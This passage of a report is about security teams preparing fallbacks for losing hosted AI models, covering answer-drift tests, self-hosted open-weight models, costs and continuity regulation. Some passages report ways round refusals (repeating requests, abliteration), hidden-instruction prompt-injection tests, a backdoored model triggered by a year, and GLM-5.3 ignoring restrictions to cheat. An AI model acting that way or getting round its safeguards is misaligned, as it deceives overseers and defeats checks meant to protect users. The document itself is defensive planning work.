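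Checking a random sample of closed alerts can save time in step 4, but it reliably catches only widespread errors. If a team rechecks 300 alerts and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the closed alerts were wrong. But an intruder hiding one attack might have changed only two or three answers out of tens of thousands. The sample would almost certainly miss them, so the alerts from critical machines need a full review.

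### A fixed test for changed answers

A team can watch for altered answers by giving the model the same test cases every day, such as old incidents for which the team knows the right answer. Suppose there are 200 cases and the model normally gets 92% right. Even if nothing has changed, the score will vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points (the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200, which is 0.019).

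A score of 90% is therefore not unusual, but a score below 86% is more than three standard deviations under the normal level and should raise an alarm. An unchanged model will score that low only about once in 700 runs, so a daily test would give a false alarm roughly every two years.

The test catches large changes much better than small ones. A single run has about a 98% chance of setting off the alarm if the model's true accuracy falls to 80%, but only about a 16% chance if it falls to 88%. The team may be able to set a tighter limit, because a model tends to get the same cases right every time, so its scores may vary by less than two points. Twenty runs during a quiet week would give the team a better estimate of that variation.

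The test could miss a targeted change. If an intruder trains the model to ignore one piece of malware, the score will stay at 92% unless the test includes that malware. An intruder who can read the team's requests might also recognize the test cases and leave those answers unchanged. The team can make this harder by regularly adding new cases and mixing them in with ordinary work. The test can't detect data theft, because copying a request doesn't change the answer.

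Most alarms will probably have an innocent explanation, such as the provider updating the model or a safeguard handing some of the cases to a weaker one. The team still needs to know about these changes. When the score drops, the team should stop letting the AI close alerts by itself, run the cases through a second model and ask the provider what has changed. If the second model still gets its usual score, the test cases are probably fine and the problem is in the first model or its connection.

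## Can a model on the defender's own hardware take over?

A self-hosted model can take over much of a security team's AI work. The best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the best hosted ones, and one of them was good enough to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But the hardware for such a model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take months to arrive. The team also has to set and enforce its own limits on what the model may do.

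### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model is behind hosted models by finding how long ago a hosted model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and found that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. It matched Fable 5, so a team that lost access to Fable 5 in June could now download a model with a similar overall score.

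Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the gap grows each day until a better open model appears.

The gap is wider on security tasks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives an October estimate from the research group Epoch AI. At the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested earlier models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

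The lower and upper ends of that range come from different kinds of work. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart or finding a flaw in a website. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

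Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, since the questions and answers can appear in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Figures from Amazon (2026) fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a common programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, both ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%.

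A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability if hosted models have just improved sharply. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best hosted models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. A team that uses AI to prove how dangerous a flaw is would notice that difference, but an analyst sorting log entries probably wouldn't.

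### Which jobs a weaker model can do

Most of these security tests measure skill at attacking, so they are only indirect evidence about defense. The most direct evidence is GLM-5.2's work on the Hugging Face investigation. A much smaller machine can handle routine lookups, since the university SOC's assistant ran on one desktop-sized computer. The software around the model also matters. Tsegai and colleagues greatly reduced the share of attack alerts that their system missed without changing the model, so a team may gain more from improving its tools than from getting a model a few months newer.

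Weaker models are safest to use for short jobs that an analyst can check quickly, such as writing a SIEM query, putting events in order, pulling account names and addresses out of a log, explaining a script or drafting a report. They are less suited to searching a network for hours without supervision, finding unknown flaws or making large changes to software. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a private programming test in which models rewrote tools in a different programming language. GLM-5.2's versions passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. A team that has to use a weaker model for a long job can break the job into steps and have someone check each result.

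Much smaller models may be enough for routine work. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*). If that is still true, a good gaming PC can now run a model about as capable as the best hosted ones of late 2025.

Some small models specialize in security. In 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that takes up about 16 GB at full precision. Cisco reported that it matched a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters on some security tests. More recently, the company released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Models like these could label alerts, sort suspicious emails or scan code while a larger model handles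 the investigation. Scores on security quizzes are weak evidence of how well a model will handle a SOC's own alerts, so the team should test it on old cases first.

### The hardware for GLM-5.2

Sources give different sizes for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, while its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.2*, lists 753 billion. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts 753.3 billion in the published files and traces the smaller number to the headline figure for the GLM-5 family. The files probably include an extra component that speeds up the model's output. The number in the files is the one to use for planning memory.

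The full version of the model stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but can make the answers less accurate. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so the parameters need about 753 GB in total. The model uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which keeps it fairly fast. But the set it uses changes from token to token, so the computer has to keep all the parameters in memory.

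| Version | Memory for the weights | Nvidia H200 chips (141 GB each) | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 4 | 187 GB |
| 8-bit | 753 GB | 8 | 375 GB |
| 16-bit | 1,507 GB | 16 | 749 GB |

The leftover memory holds the text the model is working on. Long logs or several analysts working at once use it up quickly. APXML's *GLM-5.2*, a hardware calculator, also gives a figure of 16 chips for the full version.

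The 8-bit version is the most sensible starting point because it fits on one standard eight-chip server. CAISI used it for its tests because Z.ai seems to offer customers the same version. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that the rounding hadn't made the model much worse. A 4-bit version needs half as many chips, but the team should compare it with the 8-bit one on real cases before relying on it.

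In 2025, an eight-chip H200 server typically sold for $300,000 to $400,000. Chip and memory shortages may have changed the price, so a team needs a current quote. The team should also expect to wait months for delivery. The server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, more than many office server rooms can power and cool. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year would cost about $13,000, which is probably far less than the salary of someone who can maintain it.

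Renting is cheaper than buying for a team that needs a large model only in emergencies. Assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour, eight cost $32 an hour, or $3,840 for a five-day attack like the one on Hugging Face. Renting them all year would cost about $280,000, nearly as much as buying the server. However, the team may not find eight chips available on the day it needs them.

A server for GLM-5.2 can also run GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and needs the same amount of memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits it would take up about 1,100 of the server's 1,128 GB and leave almost no room for a log. The team would have to use a 4-bit version or buy chips with more memory. Amazon has also tuned Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easy it would initially be to run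 the model elsewhere.

A team with a small budget could start with a desktop AI computer like the one in the university SOC. Its 128 GB of memory can hold a model of about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with some room to spare.

### Four ways to set up a fallback

Cisco Talos describes four designs, which protect against different losses.

| Design | Main drawback | Which losses it covers |
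|---|---|---|
| Private hardware | High cost, long delivery times and a need for specialist staff | All four |
| Rented dedicated capacity | Often in short supply | Refusals, and trouble at the usual provider, but not trouble at the company that rents out the servers |
| Automatic rerouting of refused requests | The team has to keep two models working in similar ways | Refusals; the others only if the second model runs locally and the software also reroutes failed requests |
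| A pool shared by a sector | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it at once | Refusals; the others depend on where the pool runs |

Talos also counts a private cloud server as private hardware, but a team that uses one still depends on the cloud company.

Talos names Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry as services that can run a customer's chosen model on rented servers without adding their own refusals. If no dedicated servers are available, the customer may have to use shared ones, which can bring back the filters and the worries about data. A team that plans to rent in an emergency should therefore reserve capacity in advance, although it will pay for servers that sit idle.

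Rerouting relies on a gateway, a program that sits between the analysts and the models. If the hosted model refuses a request, the gateway sends it to a model the team controls. This is easy to set up and lets the team keep using the better hosted model for most work. But the gateway has to recognize when the hosted model has refused, and Campbell and colleagues' program flagged too many answers as refusals. A false alarm does little harm, since the local model only answers an extra request, but a vague non-answer that the gateway misses may end up in the incident report.

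Since the hosted provider receives the data even when its model refuses, it makes more sense to send attack logs and malware straight to the local model and use rerouting for everything else. The two models may respond differently to the same wording, so the team should test its standard requests on both.

The shared pool is the most speculative design. Many industries have groups that exchange warnings about attacks, known as information sharing and analysis centers. Talos suggests that their members could also pay for a model together. Universities across Germany already share open-weight models for general use, which GWDG, a computing center in Göttingen, runs on its own machines.

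If ten companies shared a $350,000 server, each would pay $35,000. Suppose each company has one five-day emergency a year, at random times. A company in an emergency would then have about a 12% chance, at any given moment, of sharing the server with at least one other (1 − (1 − 5/365)⁹). But attacks often hit several companies in a sector at once, for example through a supplier that all ten use. The server would then be slowest when the companies needed it most, so they should agree in advance whose work goes first.

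### Refusals, hijacking and broken instructions

Open-weight models refuse less security work than hosted ones, but some still refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack from a known flaw. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see what it does), which malware analysts do a lot. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A team that controls the weights can also remove much of the refusal training (abliteration), but then has to check that the model still works properly.

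A model that investigates an attack has to read text the attacker wrote, and some of that text may be instructions aimed at the model. CAISI tested this by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to generate new attacks repeatedly, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American hosted ones. The choice of open model matters, because CAISI had found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

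GLM-5.3 has a different weakness, which is that it can ignore restrictions. When the security company Irregular told it not to output code it remembered from training, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular advises organizations to test how well a model follows restrictions before they give it more access. A SOC therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "never close an alert about the payment system", and the software around the model has to block it from closing those alerts.

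Nobody outside the team will notice if someone misuses a self-hosted model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but GLM-5.3 also refused none of the attack tasks Irregular gave it. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who reached the model, could use it to plan an attack on the company.

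The team can reduce this risk by giving each analyst a separate login and storing a record of every request on another machine. The model should be able to read copies of logs but not change the originals. Like any SOC assistant, it should need a person's approval to change a system, at least until the team has seen how it behaves over several months.

### Trust in Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and many organizations hesitate to use them for security work. Running a model locally deals with the simplest worry, that data will go to China, because the weights are a file of numbers and can't send data by themselves. The software that runs them could, so the model is safest on a network with no route to the internet.

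An isolated model can still give the team wrong answers. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. In a SOC, the trigger could be the name of a hacking group, whose activity the model would then describe as harmless.

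There is some evidence of politically linked faults in a Chinese model, but not of sabotage. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered its abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking but didn't check for hidden triggers, so whether the model has any remains unknown from that assessment.

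As a precaution, defenders can run important alerts through a second model from a developer in another country. A hidden trigger would then have to be in both models to go unnoticed. This check is less reliable if one developer trained its model on the other's output, because both models may then make the same mistakes.

Some organizations can't use these models. The US defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and certain other Chinese developers off its systems, and it restricts contractors' use of such AI in defense work. A contractor that must drop Claude from that work may therefore be unable to replace it with GLM-5.2. The United States also put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, which limits what American companies can export to it. The listing doesn't in itself forbid them from downloading Z.ai's models, but legal departments may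 still object.

Ergo is the obvious alternative for these organizations. It scored 38 on an independent index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). The German site adds that Amazon's own license for Ergo has more conditions than an open-source one, so a team should read it before building anything on the model. European options seem weaker. The French model Mistral Large 4 scored 39.4% on Amazon's private programming tasks, compared with Ergo's 65.4%.

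### Getting the weights now and in the future

Defenders should download a model well before an incident. At 100 megabits per second, the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 would take about 17 hours to download, and the connection may be unavailable or unsafe during an attack. The download site could also be down or compromised. Hugging Face, which most teams would use, was the victim of the July break-in.

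A team can check a download by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with a hash from a second source. The second source is needed because an intruder who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it. Z.ai also publishes GLM-5.2 on ModelScope, a Chinese download site, so a team can compare that copy with the one on Hugging Face. The team should also record the exact version, because Z.ai updated the Hugging Face files on July 2, about two weeks after the release. If the hashes match, both sites have the same file, but the model itself could still be untrustworthy.

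Some older file formats for model weights can run hidden code when a computer opens the file, whereas the safetensors format stores only data. The team should keep an offline copy of the weights and the software that runs them, and load both from that copy at least once to make sure they work.

A downloaded model will gradually fall behind. One that is six months behind on security tasks today would be about 18 months behind after a year without a replacement. It would still read logs as well as it does now, but attackers would be using newer tools.

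Replacements for hosted AI may become harder to get as open models get better at hacking. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and make the model more secure, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Some critics want developers to go further, including Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

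China's government could also restrict future releases. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 should therefore stay available. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreign customers could keep using Chinese hosted models.

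Access to models that developers haven't published yet is less certain, because the exemption covers what is already public. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, but it isn't clear how long a license would take or whether officials would refuse one for a model especially good at hacking. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft hasn't stopped major releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, less than three weeks after the proposal.

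## What do continuity standards and regulators already require?

Continuity standards describe how an organization can keep working when something it depends on fails, and much of their advice applies to hosted AI. Financial firms in the EU and the UK are legally required to prepare for losing a supplier. Most other defenders have vaguer duties or none. Neither the EU's 2025 list of critical suppliers nor the UK's, which grew in November 2026, includes a standalone AI laboratory.

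### The two main standards

ISO 22301, the International Organization for Standardization's *Security and resilience* (2019), defines business continuity as the ability to keep delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable times and at a capacity chosen in advance. The standard is voluntary, and an organization can declare that it complies or have an outside body certify it. The organization chooses which of its parts the standard covers, so a certificate doesn't prove that anyone has planned for losing the SOC's AI.

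The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more practical guide for computer systems. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven steps, from writing a policy to keeping the plan up to date. US federal agencies must follow NIST's guidance, with some latitude, except for national security systems. It is voluntary for everyone else.

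### The main ideas, applied to a SOC

Continuity planning starts with a business impact analysis, an assessment of how the harm from a disruption grows over time. At a hospital whose SOC uses a hosted model to sort alerts and investigate attacks, the team lists the jobs that use the model and asks what would happen if it were unavailable for an hour, a day or a week. Slower containment could cause damage within minutes, while a late incident report might cause none for days. The team also lists what each job needs, such as staff, software and access keys, and decides what to restore first.

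The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest disruption to a process that the organization will accept. The recovery time objective applies to a resource that the process uses. In the hospital, the process is triage and the resource is the model. The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because the team still has a backlog to clear once a model is working again.

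Suppose the hospital gets 100 alerts an hour, its analysts can handle 40 by hand, and management wants triage caught up within 12 hours of an AI failure. Without AI, the backlog grows by 60 alerts an hour. If a fallback model lets the team handle 160 an hour, the backlog shrinks as fast as it grew, so the team has six hours to get the fallback running. If the fallback allows only 120 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour, so the team has three hours. If it allows 100 or fewer, the team never catches up unless it stops looking at some alerts.

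That last choice is easier if managers make it in advance. BSI (2024), the British standards body, uses the term "minimum business continuity objective" for the lowest acceptable level of service during a disruption. For degraded operation, a planned way of working with less AI or none, the hospital might decide that analysts will check every alert from systems holding patient records within an hour and leave low-risk alerts until Monday.

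The alternate procedures in NIST's guide include switching to other equipment, moving to another site and working by hand, but the guide warns that manual work is typically acceptable only for short disruptions. An analyst can look up suspicious addresses by hand for an afternoon. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June, and a SOC that relies heavily on a model would need a substitute model for a disruption of that length.

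Exercises test whether the plan works. For less important systems, NIST's guide recommends a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario such as a provider closing the hospital's account. For more important systems, staff carry out their duties in a simulation, and for the most important, they switch to the alternate system. Staff should also know the plan well enough to follow it without the document, which may be unavailable for the first few hours. A SOC could easily lose access to its plan and its AI assistant at the same time if both use the same login system.

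### Where the standards fit AI badly

The standards work fairly well for an outage or a government order, because the model stops and everyone knows it. They work less well for refusals, because their recovery time limits are written for services that are either up or down. A model that refuses to read malware but answers everything else still counts as up, so the time limit never takes effect.

Uptime can therefore make a model look much more dependable than it is. At 99.5% uptime, a model that refused 18.9% of incident response requests, the rate in the study of student defenders, would complete only about 81% of them (0.995 × 0.811). Even if the true rate were 5%, refusals would prevent far more answers than outages. ISO's definition of a disruption is broad enough to include refusals, since it covers any unplanned drop below the expected delivery of a service. To apply this definition,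 a team has to decide how much of each task it expects the model to complete.

The standards also assume that a substitute produces the same output. A database restored from a good backup holds the same records, but a second model may give different answers even if it is equally accurate. Suppose two models each decide correctly whether to close or escalate 92% of alerts. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 15% of alerts (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). The hospital could switch models on time and still start closing alerts that the old model would have escalated. NIST's guide does tell organizations to test how a system performs on alternate equipment. For a model, that test has to cover answer quality as well as speed.

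After a breach at the provider, a team trying to meet a tight recovery time objective could reconnect too early. NIST's guide partly addresses this risk, because its final phase calls for testing the system before returning to normal work.

### What EU law requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made much of this practice compulsory for banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 17, 2025. They must analyze the impact of severe disruptions, set recovery times and test their continuity plans at least once a year, though the smallest firms have lighter duties.

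If a technology service supports a "critical or important function", the firm also needs an exit strategy, which is a documented, tested plan for moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house without interrupting the business. The plan has to account for a decline in the quality of the service as well as the supplier's failure or the end of the contract. DORA could therefore apply when a model starts refusing a bank's malware samples, even if the service still meets its uptime target.

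Whether a bank needs an exit strategy for its SOC's AI depends on how it classifies the work. DORA's definition of critical or important functions includes those whose failure would seriously impair the firm's compliance with its legal duties, and DORA requires firms to detect attacks. A bank would struggle to argue that monitoring alerts is unimportant, but it could more easily argue that the AI only makes monitoring faster. Few AI users in the SANS survey called AI mission-critical, and banks that don't consider it mission-critical may not write an exit strategy for it.

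An exit strategy also works best when there is time to carry it out. DORA requires contracts for important services to include a transition period during which the provider keeps delivering the service. That helps if the provider ends the contract, but not if a government orders the provider to stop.

DORA addresses concentration risk, the danger of many organizations relying on the same few suppliers, partly by making each firm assess its own dependence. Before signing a contract for an important service, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. A bank that keeps its logs in Amazon's cloud and wants to use Claude there too would have to weigh the alternatives, but it could still go ahead because DORA sets no limit on concentration.

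Supervisors also watch the largest suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began their selection with the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep. Their criteria included how easily firms could replace each supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups into cloud, data center, network and financial technology providers.

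None of the 19 is a standalone AI laboratory, and the number hadn't changed by July 2026, when Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* appeared. The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models through their clouds. Supervisors can therefore examine the servers that carry many banks' AI requests, but don't have the same powers over Anthropic or OpenAI.

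Another EU law, the AI Act, does apply to those laboratories. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to keep serving any customer.

### The UK regime

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under the regime on July 13, 2026. On November 17, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a standalone AI laboratory. Earlier in the year, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the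 end of 2026.

Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says that a designated supplier can be required to test itself against disruption scenarios, report incidents to regulators and affected firms, and undergo reviews by outside experts. The oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system, so Google's or Microsoft's designation doesn't necessarily extend to its AI models.

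Designating an AI laboratory would probably give banks faster and fuller reports of its outages and break-ins. It would help less with refusals or foreign orders, because the regime concerns a service's resilience and can't override another government.

Financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and insurers, expects firms to plan for a "stressed exit" from important outsourcing, meaning a sudden departure after a supplier fails. A stressed exit is closer to what happened in June than an orderly move at the end of a contract. From 2027, firms will also have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on, according to Linklaters.

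### What officials say about relying on a few AI providers

Financial authorities now treat AI suppliers as a possible source of failures across many firms. According to a summary by UK Finance, the British banking trade body, the Bank of England's July 2026 stability report counted frontier AI providers among the suppliers that many firms share. The Bank warned that a security breach at such a supplier, or a precautionary shutdown, could disrupt several firms at once. It also expects important technology suppliers to be resilient even if they have not been designated.

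The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that advances in AI are linking financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In an August letter to G20 ministers, he asked firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

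In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on the suppliers' assurances and contracts, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). A firm without deep knowledge of its suppliers' systems would find it hard to tell whether two AI products depend on the same model.

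Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in a survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and its figures cover AI across the whole business, so they don't measure how much banks' security teams depend on these suppliers.

Most of this official work hasn't yet produced rules about losing access to a model. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury jointly told firms to strengthen their protection, detection, containment and response against faster AI-driven attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). A firm that buys more hosted AI to meet those expectations could become more dependent on the same few providers. The Bank plans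 to consult on technology risk rules that take frontier AI into account, and is considering AI scenarios for its cyber tests. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee that an industry group it set up with the FCA in 2025 is also studying concentration among model providers.

Cybersecurity agencies seem to have paid more attention to attackers' use of AI and to the safety of AI systems than to dependence on a few suppliers. One partial exception is the guidance for industrial control systems that the US agency CISA and partners in several countries published in December 2025. It advised operators to maintain human oversight and failsafes so that critical equipment can keep running if an AI system fails. The same advice would suit a security operations center, but the guidance wasn't written for one and isn't binding.

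### Which defenders have no such duty

| Rule or standard | Who has to follow it | What it requires if AI is lost |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | Continuity plans and yearly tests; an exit strategy if the AI supports a critical or important function |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine designated suppliers | Tests and incident reports from the suppliers, but no plan from their customers |
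| UK outsourcing and resilience rules | UK financial firms | Plans for losing important suppliers |
| NIST's guide | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | A contingency plan for each information system |
| ISO 22301 | Only organizations that choose it or promise it in a contract | A continuity plan for whatever the organization includes |

No rule in this table requires a private company outside finance to plan for losing its AI, unless the company has adopted ISO 22301 voluntarily or under a contract. That leaves out most manufacturers, retailers, universities, charities and software companies, as well as the volunteers who maintain open-source code. None of these rules would have required Hugging Face to have a fallback model ready in July.

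Some of these defenders have more general duties. The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organizations in 18 sectors, including energy companies, healthcare providers and outside firms that run security operations centers. These organizations must plan for continuity and manage risks from their suppliers, but the directive doesn't specifically require a substitute AI model. US hospitals need contingency plans for the systems that hold patients' electronic records, but a plan could meet this legal requirement without covering the model that the hospital's security team uses to investigate an attack.

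## How does a security team write and test a plan for losing AI?

A plan for losing AI can fit on a few pages. It lists the jobs AI does, how long each can wait, what will replace the model and who decides to switch. Testing the plan is harder than writing it, because a fallback model can do well in a demonstration and still leave analysts with more alerts than they can read.

A hypothetical food distributor has 5,000 employees. Its security operations center gets 2,000 alerts a day, and a hosted model closes 85% of them. Ten analysts work each day, and each can check 40 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 minutes.

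### What the AI does now

The head of the SOC starts by asking the analysts what they use AI for. Company policies won't list every use. Bromiley found that 39% of organizations use generative AI for security work informally, with no policy. Vendors' products may also contain an AI model that nobody on the team chose.

A team could put off some of these jobs for weeks, such as creating training materials and writing security policies. In Bromiley's survey, the most common uses of AI were analyzing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%), with training materials (48%) and security policies (42%) close behind.

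The list should include the instructions analysts have written for the model. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts kept several named versions and switched between them. Each version set the order of checks and the layout of the report. A team that stores these instructions only in its provider's service will lose them along with the model.

### How fast the backlog grows

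On a normal day, the distributor's AI closes 1,700 alerts and leaves 300 for the analysts. They can check 400, so they have room for 100 more.

Without AI, all 2,000 daily alerts go to analysts who can check only 400, so the backlog grows by 1,600 a day and reaches 4,800 after three days. If the analysts took alerts in no particular order, an alert about a real attack that arrived in those three days would have an 80% chance of still being unread.

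When the AI returns, it closes 85% of the backlog and leaves 720 alerts for people. The analysts can handle 100 of these a day on top of their normal work, so they need about seven days to catch up. Each day without AI therefore adds 2.4 days of catch-up work. The backlog from a 19-day loss, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, would take more than six weeks to clear.

Managers can use the same ratio to set a limit on how long the team works without AI. If they want the team to catch up within a day of getting AI back, the limit is ten hours. The distributor sets its recovery time objective for triage at four hours, which leaves some room for a slow start.

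If 2,000 alerts arrive each day and people can check 400, the fallback must close at least 80% of them. In general, the minimum share is 1 − (alerts people can check ÷ alerts that arrive). At exactly 80%, any backlog stays the same size, so the team needs a somewhat higher share to shrink it.

An attack can raise the share of alerts the fallback must close just when the team needs it. If two analysts leave triage to investigate, the other eight can check 320 alerts a day, and the fallback has to close 84%. If alerts also rise to 2,500 a day, it has to close 87%. Even the usual AI, which closes 85%, would fall behind, so the plan needs a way to set some alerts aside whether or not the AI is working.

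The result depends heavily on how long analysts spend on each alert. Twelve minutes is enough for a quick check, but Prophet Security's respondents said an investigation takes about 75 minutes. At that speed, ten analysts would finish 64 investigations a day, and the fallback would have to close about 97% of alerts. A team should time its own analysts before it adopts a standard.

### A fallback for each job

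| Job | How long it can wait | First fallback | If that fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attack logs and malware during an incident | 30 minutes | Self-hosted model on a desktop AI computer | Larger open-weight model on rented servers |
| Sorting routine alerts | 4 hours | Second hosted provider | Analysts, who start with the most important systems |
| Writing SIEM queries | 1 day | The same self-hosted model | A library of saved queries |
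| Checking the company's own code for flaws | 1 week | Second hosted provider, with verified access | Ordinary scanning tools |
| Writing policies, training materials and routine reports | 2 weeks | People | Postpone the work |

The distributor sends routine alerts to a second hosted provider because the volume is high and the content rarely sets off a safeguard. It sends attack logs and malware to the self-hosted model, which will probably refuse less often and keeps the evidence in-house. The team also gets verified access from both hosted providers but doesn't count on it during an incident, because, as Rob T. Lee wrote for SANS, a fallback has to be a tested model rather than an exception process.

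In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia also recommends a mix of local and hosted models, though she has an interest in the subject because she teaches a SANS course on using local models in investigations. She argues that local models cost less for large volumes of data and avoid rate limits, which providers design for the average user and not for someone feeding in huge logs. She still expects hosted models to be better for some work. Rate limits are easy to overlook, but a team can hit one in the middle of an investigation even if the model never refuses a request.

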